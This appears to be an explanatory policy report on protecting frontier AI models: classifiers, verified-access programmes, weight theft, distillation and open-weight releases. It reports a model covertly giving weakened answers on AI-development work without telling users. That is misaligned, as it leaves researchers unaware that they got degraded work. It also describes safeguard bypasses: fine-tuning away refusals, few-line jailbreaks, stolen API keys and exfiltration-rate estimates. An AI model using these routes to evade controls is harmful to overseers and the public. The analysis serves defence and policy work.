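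Because the weights are identical, a gap between Fable's and Mythos's scores on the same test shows how much performance the safeguards take away. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding by AI agents, the previous version of Fable, 5.1, scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. Five points is a noticeable loss for programmers, most of whom have nothing to do with hacking. On a test of scientific research, the 5.2 versions were only 0.7 points apart, which could easily be due to chance.

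When Anthropic released Fable 5, it initially and deliberately blocked almost all biology requests, including legitimate ones from biologists. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the model could give significant help to someone developing a biological weapon. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release for everyone by weeks or months. At launch, Anthropic described the safeguards as "still stricter than would be ideal".

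Over several weeks that summer, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from experts, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In August, Anthropic reported that biology requests fell back to the weaker model about 85% less often. Most of the improvement was for everyday questions, such as how to interpret a lab result. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

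Anthropic could change the rules without retraining the model. Removal doesn't allow this kind of revision. If Anthropic had filtered biology out of Fable's training data, it would have had to retrain Fable to let users discuss their lab results again.

Anthropic has also eased its restrictions on cybersecurity. With Fable 5.1, it expected users of its coding tool to see about 60% fewer interruptions per session. Part of the reduction comes from a change in policy, since users may now search for software vulnerabilities but still can't use Fable to develop exploits, so the figure doesn't measure how much better the classifier has become at telling attackers from defenders. Requests for penetration testing, in which a company hires people to try to break into its own systems, still go to an Opus model.

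A host can also tighten controls quickly. The news site DIGIT reported that customers lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for part of mid-2026 after Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic noted that other models could find the same vulnerabilities. When Fable 5 returned, Mythos 5 was available only to a group of US organisations, with the government's approval. Nobody could have withdrawn a model that people had already downloaded. But the withdrawal also cut off all legitimate users, who had nothing to do with the bypass.

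### How users get verified

Security professionals whose work Fable blocks can apply for fewer restrictions. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three levels of access, as of October 2026:

| Level | Work it covers | Who can apply | Most users allowed | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
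| Red Team | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

Individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. All applicants describe their security work. Applicants for Red Team access also need evidence such as staff certificates, an entry in an industry register or an edited report of an earlier test. They must confirm that they use background checks and company-controlled devices. Anthropic and the US government together review every application for Specialized access.

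The programme requires customers to let Anthropic keep their data so that it can look for misuse. For Fable and Mythos models, it keeps the data for 30 days by default. Some customers can't accept this because their work is confidential, and some of them have exemptions. For others, Anthropic is introducing a system that keeps the records in the customer's own cloud storage and runs automated monitoring there. By default, the customer's staff do any human review. This should work well when an employee misuses the model, but less well when the whole company is dishonest, since it would be reviewing itself.

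Approval changes only the cybersecurity safeguards. A penetration tester with Red Team access still faces the same restrictions on biology as everyone else. The customer's administrator can limit access to specific teams, and Anthropic can narrow or withdraw it at any time.

Anthropic developed a separate programme for biologists with the US government. It gives approved professionals access to Mythos with safeguards designed for research and development.

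Only organisations can join OpenAI's trusted access programme for biology, according to its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. Applicants must prove who they are, that they belong to the organisation and that they have authority to apply on its behalf. The proposed research must fit the organisation's mission, and the organisation may use the access only for the work in its approved application, such as vaccine development or public health. GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's most capable biology model, requires a separate application.

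The institution then does much of the monitoring. It needs a way for staff to report misconduct, controls against misuse by insiders and a named person to oversee access. It must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse or unauthorised access. OpenAI can end access without a refund, and the institution generally has to cover third-party claims if someone breaks the terms. These rules give a university or drug company strong reasons to supervise its staff, but they make the programme hard for a small laboratory to join.

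OpenAI has a similar programme for security work, called Trusted Access for Cyber. In *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, George Liu describes enrolling in it and compares it to Anthropic's.

### Matching each answer to a credential

These programmes approve someone for a broad field of work. Wybitul's proposal is more precise, and ties each category of answer to the credential a user needs to see it:

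1. Experts divide a subject into categories according to how often each kind of knowledge serves harmful purposes.
2. The developer decides what users must prove to see each category.
3. When the model writes an answer, the server works out which category it belongs to.
4. The server checks the user's credentials and sends the answer, asks for verification or refuses.

In Wybitul's example from pathogen biology, basic knowledge is open to everyone. Gene-editing protocols require an identity check, which Wybitul estimates would cost under $2 per user, and details of viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. The biscuit company might let anyone ask why syrup keeps a biscuit soft, let any employee ask which supplier to call, and give the recipe only to its production bakers. If the server is unsure about a category, it could answer and keep a more detailed log instead of refusing.

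Wybitul argues that verified access won't leave users worse off if developers require verification only for questions they would otherwise refuse. People could accept the refusal, as they do now, or verify themselves and get an answer. The argument holds as long as developers don't start refusing more. But once verification exists, developers have less reason to answer borderline questions for everyone. If they start requiring it for those questions, people who can't get verified would lose answers they used to get.

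Wybitul would accept that loss in pathogen biology. Many questions in the field look harmless individually, so an attacker can split a dangerous project into questions that a model will answer. Under the proposal, the attacker would need real credentials as well as clever wording. Wybitul considers the burden small because it would affect at most 0.85% of requests. That is a fair measure of the burden on the developer's business, but nearly all of a virologist's requests could fall within that 0.85%.

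The proposal is untested, and nobody has shown that classifiers can reliably sort answers into such fine categories. Wybitul acknowledges that some harmful knowledge may consist entirely of pieces that legitimate work also needs. One suggested version would store each category of knowledge in a removable module, and the server would check the user's permissions whenever the model used that module. An attacker who kept the module switched off to avoid the check would lose the knowledge inside it.

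### Who bears the cost

Researchers in restricted subjects are the most affected. In August 2026, Anthropic announced cheaper plans for scientists but said that researchers in biology and chemistry would still be limited to its Opus models. Methods other than classifiers can also block legitimate use, since even Token Inoculation made a model refuse some harmless virology questions.

AI researchers have also run into restrictions. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it limited the model's help with developing frontier language models without telling users when it did so. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic estimated this affected about 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic defended the restriction at first, but later made it visible and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". It also warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the classifiers.

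Hiding the restriction made it more harmful to honest researchers. Someone who sees a notice can switch tools or apply for an exemption. Without a notice, they may mistake a deliberately weakened answer for the best the model can do, and perhaps build an experiment on it.

Visible restrictions still get in the way of some safety research. Kyle O'Brien, the *Deep Ignorance* author, reported in autumn 2026 that Fable's safeguards had flagged parts of a pretraining project on AI safety. Fable could start and monitor training runs, but had problems with more ambitious work on computing infrastructure, especially analysing detailed records of chip activity. O'Brien did not yet know how much the switch to an Opus model would slow the research. This is one researcher's experience, but it shows that a classifier that flags work by type can't distinguish safety research from an attempt to build a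 stronger model.

Verification reduces these problems for people who can get it, though they may have to wait. In October 2026, Anthropic said that high demand was pushing Red Team reviews past the two-week target. Access to Mythos through another company's cloud service begins about five business days after approval, and rejected applicants can reapply after a week. In an earlier version of its guidance, Anthropic said that it expected to reject some eligible applicants by mistake and that approved users might still have legitimate work blocked.

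People without an institution have fewer options. An independent security researcher can get Defense access from Anthropic but can't apply for Red Team access. Small testing firms can apply, but one without a recognised accreditation must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers and show recent work for a client. These requirements can shut out a new firm that needs the access to win its first clients. OpenAI's biology programme has no route for individuals, and OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is open only to selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company.

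An organisation's location can also count against it. Anthropic considers the local legal environment, the risk that someone could divert the capabilities, and whether anyone could compel the organisation to hand over access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or police. Wybitul warned in 2025 that requiring certificates that don't exist in every country would shut out legitimate researchers, and suggested that developers approve these researchers by hand until better checks exist. Anthropic has said that projects in a grant programme for rare disease research might be eligible for exemptions if they were likely to trigger its biology classifiers.

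Developers don't deny that these safeguards hinder legitimate users. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers, and calls its approach deliberately conservative. Anthropic argues that misuse in biology could be catastrophic and that skilled attackers disguise dangerous work as ordinary research. That risk is a good reason to be strict about virology, where harmless and dangerous questions are alike. It doesn't explain why questions about lab results went to a weaker model for weeks. Anthropic's other argument does, which is that the alternative was to release nothing until the classifier improved.

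It is harder to judge whether the balance is right today. Anthropic's figures of 85% and 60% are reductions from an earlier level, so they don't measure how often legitimate requests from biologists or penetration testers still fail. A developer could show this by publishing separate false-alarm rates for virologists, security teams and other affected professions.

### How access leaks

Verification establishes who opened an account, but someone else may end up using it. Approved users can share their passwords or sell their access, and passwords can be stolen. Ordinary accounts are also worth reselling to people a developer has banned or won't serve.

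Fake accounts are another route, and Anthropic says that people trying to copy its models' abilities often use thousands at once. Requiring a photo ID and a business registration makes each fake account much more expensive to create, so fake accounts should be a bigger problem for ordinary access than for the verified programmes.

Several of Anthropic's requirements limit the damage from a leak. For Defense access, the digital keys that let software connect to the model expire within seven days, so a stolen key works for a week at most. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will stop accepting such keys for this level. The limits of 75 and 25 users at the higher levels make it harder for a customer to add outsiders unnoticed.

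Customers also need separate approval before they use their access to serve anyone else. A security firm can apply to run the model on its clients' behalf and give them a finished report, but Anthropic doesn't yet approve products that let clients prompt the model themselves.

None of this stops an approved person from misusing their access, and monitoring may catch them only after they have the answers they wanted. Filtering and removable modules have the same weakness if the developer gives approved users a fuller version of the model, because anyone allowed to see dangerous information can pass it on.

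## Stolen weights and knowledge copied through outputs

Classifiers and identity checks protect a model only while everyone has to use it through the developer's servers. A thief who copies the weights can run the model elsewhere without these protections. Other attackers collect enough of the model's answers to train their own model, without copying the weights. What each attacker gets depends on where the developer put the dangerous knowledge.

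### How hard weights are to steal

*Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organisation RAND (2024), explains that weights are an attractive target because stealing them spares a thief the enormous amounts of data, computing and expertise needed to train a leading model. To run the stolen model, the thief needs only its architecture, which they might infer from the weights, and computing, whose cost RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens.

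RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 kinds of attack, from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. It then defined five security levels, each based on the attackers it should stop. The last column shows how many independent layers of defence RAND recommends, where it gives a number.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attacks | |
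| SL3 | Criminal gangs, industrial spies and insiders | 2 |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | 4 |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 8 |

According to RAND, nobody could reach SL5 in 2024, and reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. The experts largely agreed about the first two levels but not the top two. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

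Developers don't publicly state which level they have reached, according to *Security*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI. But Anthropic does say which attackers it expects to stop. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the stronger security introduced with Claude Opus 4. In February 2026, Anthropic said this security should protect weights against most criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. The company excluded from this claim state programmes that specifically target it, about ten other groups with state-level resources, and sophisticated insiders. The last category covers anyone who has lasting access to the systems that process the weights or can request temporary access.

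In May 2025, Anthropic widened the range of insiders that its security target excludes. Before then, it excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. The target therefore covers the criminals in RAND's definition of SL3 but not all of the insiders.

Anthropic still held in August 2026 that no frontier developer could stop the most capable states from stealing model weights, according to a summary on the security blog rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic expects the problem to get harder, partly because if classifiers, identity checks and defences against copying all improve, theft becomes a relatively easier way to get an unrestricted model. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, the company has started two ambitious research projects as part of a plan for security against the best-resourced attackers.

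One of the ten controls that Anthropic lists is a cap on how fast data can leave sensitive systems. Suppose a model's weights take up 2 terabytes, and a thief can send out 1 megabyte a second without setting off an alarm:

2,000,000 megabytes ÷ 1 megabyte per second = 2,000,000 seconds ≈ 23 days

That gives the security team more than three weeks to notice. RAND's experts disagreed about such caps. Some considered them extremely useful, while others thought they were both ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

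RAND cites leaks of two leading models, one from Meta in 2023 and one from Mistral in 2024, though it treats one of the two cases as debatable. The small number of public cases is weak evidence that weights are safe. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

### What a thief gets

Claude Fable and Claude Mythos have the same weights, so anyone who stole Fable's would also have Mythos, without being vetted as Mythos users are.

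The table shows what a thief gets under each design. Researchers who fine-tune a model whose weights they have are working with the same access as a thief, so their experiments are direct evidence for several of the entries.

| Design | What the thief gets | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | All the knowledge, behind refusals that a little fine-tuning undoes | Experiments |
| Password or marker | All the knowledge, which fine-tuning can unlock without the password | Experiments for passwords, reasoning for markers |
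| Server-side controls | All the knowledge, with no server checks | Reasoning |
| Unlearning | Suppressed knowledge, most of which usually returns after brief fine-tuning | Experiments |
| Data filtering | A model that still has to learn the subject, from text the thief supplies | Experiments on models of up to 6.9 billion parameters |
| Module stored with the main weights | All the knowledge, once the thief switches the module on | Reasoning |
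| Module stored elsewhere | A model about as ignorant as a filtered one | Experiments with short fine-tuning attacks |
| Retrieval, with the documents on the same machines | The model and the documents | Reasoning |
| Retrieval, with the documents elsewhere | A model that can read the documents but doesn't have them, plus any facts left in its weights | Experiments on small models |

The entry for separately stored modules applies to those trained from the start, as in GRAM. When Jin and colleagues moved knowledge out of models that were already trained, much more of it remained in them.

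Filtering and separate storage protect least against state agencies, which can probably get the missing material elsewhere. They are a bigger obstacle to a criminal gang that steals weights to sell, or to the gang's customers.

Filtering can also leave the developer with a collection of removed text to protect. To keep the biscuit recipe out of the model, the developer has to find the memo and the baker's posts, and may then keep them in a folder. For a dangerous subject, that folder would contain the material a thief needs for fine-tuning, already gathered in one place. A developer who plans to train a second model for approved users has a reason to keep the folder, and should guard it as carefully as the weights.

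### Keeping a module on separate machines

Suppose a developer has trained a model with a removable virology module and wants to store the module on better-guarded machines. The obvious arrangement leaves the rest of the model, the core, where it is and calls on the module when an approved user needs it. But a GRAM module works inside every layer, so the two sets of machines would have to exchange data at each layer for every token. With 60 layers and a round trip of 0.05 milliseconds within one data centre, the added delay is:

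60 × 0.05 = 3 milliseconds per token

A 500-token answer would take an extra 1.5 seconds, which most virologists would tolerate. If the guarded machines were in another city and each round trip took 5 milliseconds, the same answer would take an extra 2.5 minutes.

Alternatively, the developer can put a second copy of the core beside the module and send approved users' whole requests there. Each request then makes one round trip, so the delay is negligible. The developer pays for the guarded site, its staff and enough spare computing capacity for busy periods. If approved users make 1% of all requests, the site needs about 1% of the host's computing plus that spare capacity.

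The second arrangement also makes it easier to limit what leaves the site. In Roland and colleagues' 800-million-parameter model, each module was about 6% of the size of the core. If the same proportion held for the 2-terabyte model, the module would be about 120 gigabytes, and a thief sending out 1 megabyte a second would need about 33 hours to steal it, compared with 23 days for the 2-terabyte model. To make stealing the module take 23 days, the developer would have to lower the cap to about 60 kilobytes a second.

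That is still enough for text. A 500-token answer takes up about 2 kilobytes, so the site could send out 30 answers a second. It isn't nearly enough for the first arrangement. If each layer's output is a list of 10,000 numbers at 2 bytes each, the module has to send out:

60 × 10,000 × 2 bytes = 1.2 megabytes per token

At 60 kilobytes a second, each token would take 20 seconds. A developer who wants a strict cap therefore has to run the whole request on the guarded machines.

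Anthropic already runs one version of its models, Claude Gov, on Amazon's clouds for secret and top-secret work, according to the company's February 2026 account. Claude Gov refuses fewer national security requests, and its users need at least a Secret clearance. But it starts from a commercial model, so anyone who stole the commercial weights would have most of its knowledge. Moving a module to a secure setting protects more, because the public model never contained the module's knowledge. Claude Gov also shows a possible drawback of isolation, since Anthropic said it did not monitor how people used the model.

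A module is still exposed while it is in use, because the guarded machines have to load it into memory and accept requests from outside. RAND's strictest storage rules, which cut the weights off from every outside network, exempt models in production. One partial remedy is confidential computing, in which special hardware protects data even while a program is using it. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that it would be a major improvement, but it wasn't ready for production in mid-2024.

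Training also exposes the module to theft. The module and the core are trained together, so the training machines and any saved copies contain both. RAND lists less secure extra copies among the ways thieves can get weights, and guarding the module does little good if an old copy remains on the training machines.

Retrieval is easier to separate because the server fetches only a few passages for each question, so keeping the documents on other machines adds little delay. However, the passages must enter the main model's input as readable text, and an intruder on that server could collect them one request at a time. Separate machines also don't fix the leaks caused by badly set permissions.

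### Copying a model through its answers

Someone can also gain access to a powerful model without stealing it. In April 2026, according to rud.is, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic used a flaw in a data collection platform to obtain an API key. For about two weeks, the key gave access to several models, including Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it and said the contractors had not accessed any weights. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was most worried that the contractors might have used the key for distillation.

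Distillation is different from recovering memorised text. A model can memorise passages from its training data and repeat them word for word. If the staff memo is one of them, a single answer could reveal the whole recipe. An attacker gains little by recovering a published paper, which is available elsewhere. Private documents and documents their owners have since taken down are a bigger concern. A filter that catches every copy of a document prevents this kind of leak, and a classifier can block a passage it recognises.

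A copier who uses distillation wants the model's abilities rather than its sources, and needs many answers to train on. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale. It attributed more than 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in total:

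16 million exchanges ÷ 24,000 accounts ≈ 670 exchanges per account

A busy programmer might send that many, which is one reason Anthropic looks for patterns across accounts. Many of the prompts seemed harmless individually but arrived in tens of thousands of variations. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

In September 2026, three US agencies made a broader accusation, that six Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, according to the news site MeriTalk. The Chinese embassy had called an earlier White House accusation "pure slander", PC Gamer reported.

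The campaigns Anthropic described mainly sought skill in reasoning, coding and using tools, not knowledge of weapons. But Anthropic warns that copied models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and coding skill is also useful for breaking into computers.

Anthropic now tries to make its models' outputs less useful for training copies. According to rud.is, it shows users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text, and has a small model shorten much of what Fable 5 writes between tool calls. To test these defences, Anthropic fine-tuned other models on the resulting text. The copies gained clearly less skill in coding and cybersecurity, but the results for biology were mixed. This may be because a biological fact can appear in the final answer, which the defences don't change, while a coding model also learns from the intermediate steps.

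Anthropic describes the defences as "not yet highly robust" against people who try to get around them. The defences also leave honest users with less information about how the model reached its answer.

### What permitted answers can pass on

Classifiers stop a copier from collecting forbidden answers directly, but the permitted ones may still help. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) trained an open model on a safeguarded model's permitted answers. This closed about 40% of the gap in hazardous ability between the open model and an unrestricted frontier model.

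It isn't clear how much of this gain depends on the first model knowing the dangerous material. That knowledge may improve its permitted answers, in which case removing it would make them less useful to a copier. But the answers may instead teach general skill in neighbouring subjects, or help the open model use knowledge it already had, and then a filtered model would pass on much of the same benefit. Repeating the experiment with a filtered model as the teacher would help separate these explanations.

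The case for removal is stronger for particular facts. A model that never learned about the treacle can't reveal it, however many answers a copier collects. At most, the copier gets general baking knowledge that someone might use to work it out. If the recipe is in the weights, the model may reveal it through a jailbreak, a badly worded rule or an approved account.

Unlearning may also protect better against someone who copies a model through its outputs than against someone who steals its weights. In Lee, Foote and colleagues' experiments with small models, student models could learn from an unlearned teacher's outputs without picking up the knowledge still hidden in the teacher's weights. A thief who had those weights could bring the knowledge back. The protection against copying lasts only as long as prompts fail to bring out the hidden knowledge.

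A host that leaves the knowledge in the model has to guard every route to it. From May 2025 to April 2026, according to rud.is, a setting stopped Anthropic's biology classifiers from blocking anything in traffic from companies Anthropic paid for human feedback on its models. About 50,000 people, vetted only by those companies, had roughly 133 million exchanges with the models. The setting also turned off the log of what the classifiers would have flagged. Anthropic later searched the conversations it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse. If the models had lacked the most dangerous biology, users could have obtained much less dangerous information from them during those eleven months.

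## Releasing open weights

A developer who publishes a model's weights gives everyone the same access that a thief would get by stealing them. The main difference is that the developer chooses when to publish and can prepare the model first.

### What survives publication

Server-side controls don't apply once a developer publishes the weights, and a little fine-tuning undoes refusal training and most unlearning. The remaining option is to remove the dangerous knowledge, either by filtering the data before training or by cutting a module or a group of experts out of the weights before publishing them.

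Even removing dangerous knowledge from a model isn't permanent. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can at most make the process burdensome.

The defence also has to withstand attacks that nobody has invented yet, because the developer can't update a copy on someone else's computer. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, the company withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a hosted model, after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

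### The case for publishing and the case against

Open weights have been essential to safety research. Most published experiments on unlearning and tampering used open-weight models, because researchers can't examine or alter weights they don't have. Casper and colleagues add that the release of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model close to the frontier of its time, let researchers study such a system independently.

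Open weights also make users less dependent on a few companies. Customers lost access to Claude Fable 5 for part of mid-2026, but nobody can take away a model that users have downloaded. A hospital can run its own copy without sending patient records to anyone. An independent security tester who doesn't qualify for Anthropic's Red Team access can use an open model instead.

The same freedom helps people with bad intentions. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards, and that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Because nobody monitors open models centrally, the harm and the good they do are equally hard to measure, so neither side can easily prove its case.

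Much of the disagreement is about the delay before open-weight models match the best closed ones. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, did about as well on a set of cyber tasks as the best models released four months earlier. In 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. During the gap, defenders with access to the best closed models can look for and fix flaws before attackers get an equally capable model with no controls.

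The argument that open weights help defenders works for software whose owners are paying attention. A model can probably find and fix a flaw more easily than it can find one and build a working attack, which should favour the defender. But many attacks hit old systems that nobody maintains. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, defends open models on the grounds that they help more organisations inspect older software that gets little attention. That would be a benefit if the organisations did it, but attackers don't have to wait for them. The argument is weaker still in biology, where developing and distributing a vaccine takes far longer than repairing a program.

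### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI's release of Kimi K3.1 Pro is the most informative recent case. The company offered the model as a hosted service in October 2026 and published the weights in November. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as the earlier Kimi K3 with much more post-training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of subjects.

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the cybersecurity part of that post in detail. Moonshot found that the model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws as post-training grew. It traced the improvement to security tasks in the reinforcement learning and security material in the mid-training data, which is used between pretraining and post-training. Moonshot removed both for the version it meant to publish, but kept the general coding tasks.

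Moonshot then used an in-house test to see whether several models could exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the figures for Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's model.

| Model | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, also open-weight | 85.7 |
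| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5 |

Few developers publish a comparison like the one between the second and fourth rows. It allows a rough estimate of how much of the improvement over K3 the removal prevented:

improvement without removal = 90.5 − 33.3 = 57.2

improvement with removal = 81.0 − 33.3 = 47.7

share prevented = 1 − 47.7 ÷ 57.2 ≈ 17%

Even that may be partly luck. The four scores match 7, 17, 18 and 19 tasks solved out of 21. A multiple of 21 tasks would fit too, but if there were only 21, the model solved two fewer after the removal, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

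If the difference is real, it is still a small obstacle. The models had three attempts at each task. Suppose that every task is equally hard and that each attempt is independent of the others. The released model then fails a single attempt with probability 0.19^(1/3), or about 0.57, and with five attempts it would solve:

1 − 0.57^5 ≈ 0.94

Two extra attempts would more than make up for the removal. The number needed in practice is probably higher, because real tasks vary in difficulty and the model may fail some of them however often it tries.

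The removal probably did so little for two reasons. K3.1 Pro is built on K3, so removing material from the later stages of training can't take out what K3 had already learned. Exploiting software also depends heavily on ordinary programming and on persistence through long tasks, which Moonshot was trying to improve. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports independent tests by Artificial Analysis that fit this explanation. K3.1 Pro scored 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests long coding tasks, up from 13% for K3. Its score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult academic questions, was 52%, up only slightly from K3's 47%.

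The score on Artificial Analysis's index of cyber ability rose from 41 to 64 over the same period, despite the removal. A mid-October version of DeepSeek V4.1-Flash scored 57, so the two companies' models rank in the opposite order from Moonshot's test.

AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) reported results on three new cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5, a model from June. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range. Anthropic had restricted Mythos 5 to approved organisations, but anyone can now download a model that did about as well on these tests.

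Refusals add little protection. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026), a stress test by the research organisation FAR.AI, found that the model refuses nearly all direct requests for harmful help but that its refusals are easy to bypass.

The model's size is some obstacle to casual users. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even if each takes up only half a byte, the weights fill 1.4 terabytes:

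1,400 gigabytes ÷ 80 gigabytes per chip ≈ 18 high-end chips

Most people will therefore rent access from a hosting company, which could run its own classifiers. But hosts don't have to, and a determined group can rent the chips directly instead.

### A delay rather than a limit

Moonshot says it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". According to Maier, Moonshot also says that K3.1 Pro is still less capable than closed models that have been public for at least three months, and that capability should spread gradually.

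The principle is a sensible minimum, and the removal may have helped Moonshot follow it. On the company's own test, its model scored below DeepSeek's and would have scored above it without the removal, though the two models' scores may differ by only one task.

But the principle only delays the spread of a capability. An open model may do in September whatever closed models could do in June, however dangerous. The comparison also treats equal scores as equal risks. People who use a closed model to break into computers have to get past classifiers and may lose their accounts, while those who run K3.1 Pro themselves face neither problem.

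The most important missing figure is a score after fine-tuning. Moonshot took security tasks out of the training, and an attacker can put similar ones back. The removal is nearly worthless if a thousand examples restore the lost ability, but it would stop nearly everyone except large companies and states if restoring it takes months of reinforcement learning on thousands of chips. The version that scored 90.5% shows what Moonshot could achieve with the security material included, but not how much data and computing somebody else would need to reach that score.

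It would also help to know how the removal affected defensive work, because Moonshot's case for open weights depends on people using them to find and fix flaws. Filtering out security material could easily make a model worse at that too.

### gpt-oss and the worst case

OpenAI had already shown how to do the missing test. Before the company released gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues tried to find out how dangerous a skilled attacker could make the model. They assumed an attacker with expertise, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They removed the model's refusals and trained it further on biology and on cybersecurity. For the biology work, they also let it search the web.

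The fine-tuned model beat o3, a hosted OpenAI model, by one point on one of the company's biology tests and did worse on the others. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach the High level in biology or cybersecurity, even after fine-tuning. It argues that anyone assessing an open release should test the ways an attacker could feasibly modify the model, including fine-tuning.

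Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with other open models. In tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, the fine-tuned version scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with web search. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little to what open models could do in biology. They noted that fine-tuning the competing models, which they hadn't done, would probably have narrowed the gap.

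Comparing a release with what is already available makes sense, because withholding a model achieves little if people can already download an equally dangerous one. But if ten developers in turn each publish a model 3 points better than the last, the best open model improves by 30 points even though no single release made a large difference. A developer therefore needs a fixed limit as well as a comparison, and OpenAI's "High" level served as such a limit.

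The study is less encouraging about filtering. OpenAI had screened gpt-oss's pretraining text for hazardous material, especially on biosecurity, and had cut several biology collections by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted model trained without that cut, after removing o4-mini's refusals. The two models did about equally well on general tests, so gpt-oss should have been worse at biology if the cut had worked, but it was not.

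The two models differed in other ways that could have hidden an effect. Halving a collection is also much milder than removing it, since a model that misses one paper on a subject can usually learn the same facts from another. Wallace and colleagues also conclude, more hopefully, that an attacker may gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology text.

OpenAI's results describe the attacks its researchers could mount in August 2025. The weights are still in circulation, and attackers can now combine them with better training methods and better software for running AI agents. Developers can't anticipate all such improvements when they test a model before release, so they should leave a wide margin below whatever limit they set.

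### When a filter leaves too much behind

Filtering has also had disappointing results in models that work with biological sequences rather than text. The developers of Evo 2, an open-weight model trained on DNA, left viruses that infect humans out of its training data. In *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Siegel and Henderson describe a study by Princeton, Scale AI and others that tested whether the model could make predictions about those viruses anyway.

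Wei and colleagues restored much of Evo 2's missing ability with less than an hour of fine-tuning on one chip. Even without fine-tuning, they could read predictions from the model's internal activity that were about as accurate as those from a model trained on unfiltered data. These predictions were still poor. On one task, their correlation with real measurements was only about 0.2, where 1 would be perfect, and Wei and colleagues consider this far too low for reliable misuse. The study therefore shows that the filter didn't work as intended, but it doesn't show that Evo 2 is dangerous.

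Results like these suggest to Casper and colleagues that filtering lasts when it removes a whole field of science or engineering, but not when it removes a niche topic or tries to prevent a tendency such as toxicity. A likely reason is that a model can easily fill a narrow gap from related material. For example, if a bakery's ginger biscuit recipe is hidden but the model has read the recipes for its other dark biscuits, which all contain black treacle, it can probably guess that the ginger biscuits do too. But removing a whole field also does the most damage to legitimate science.

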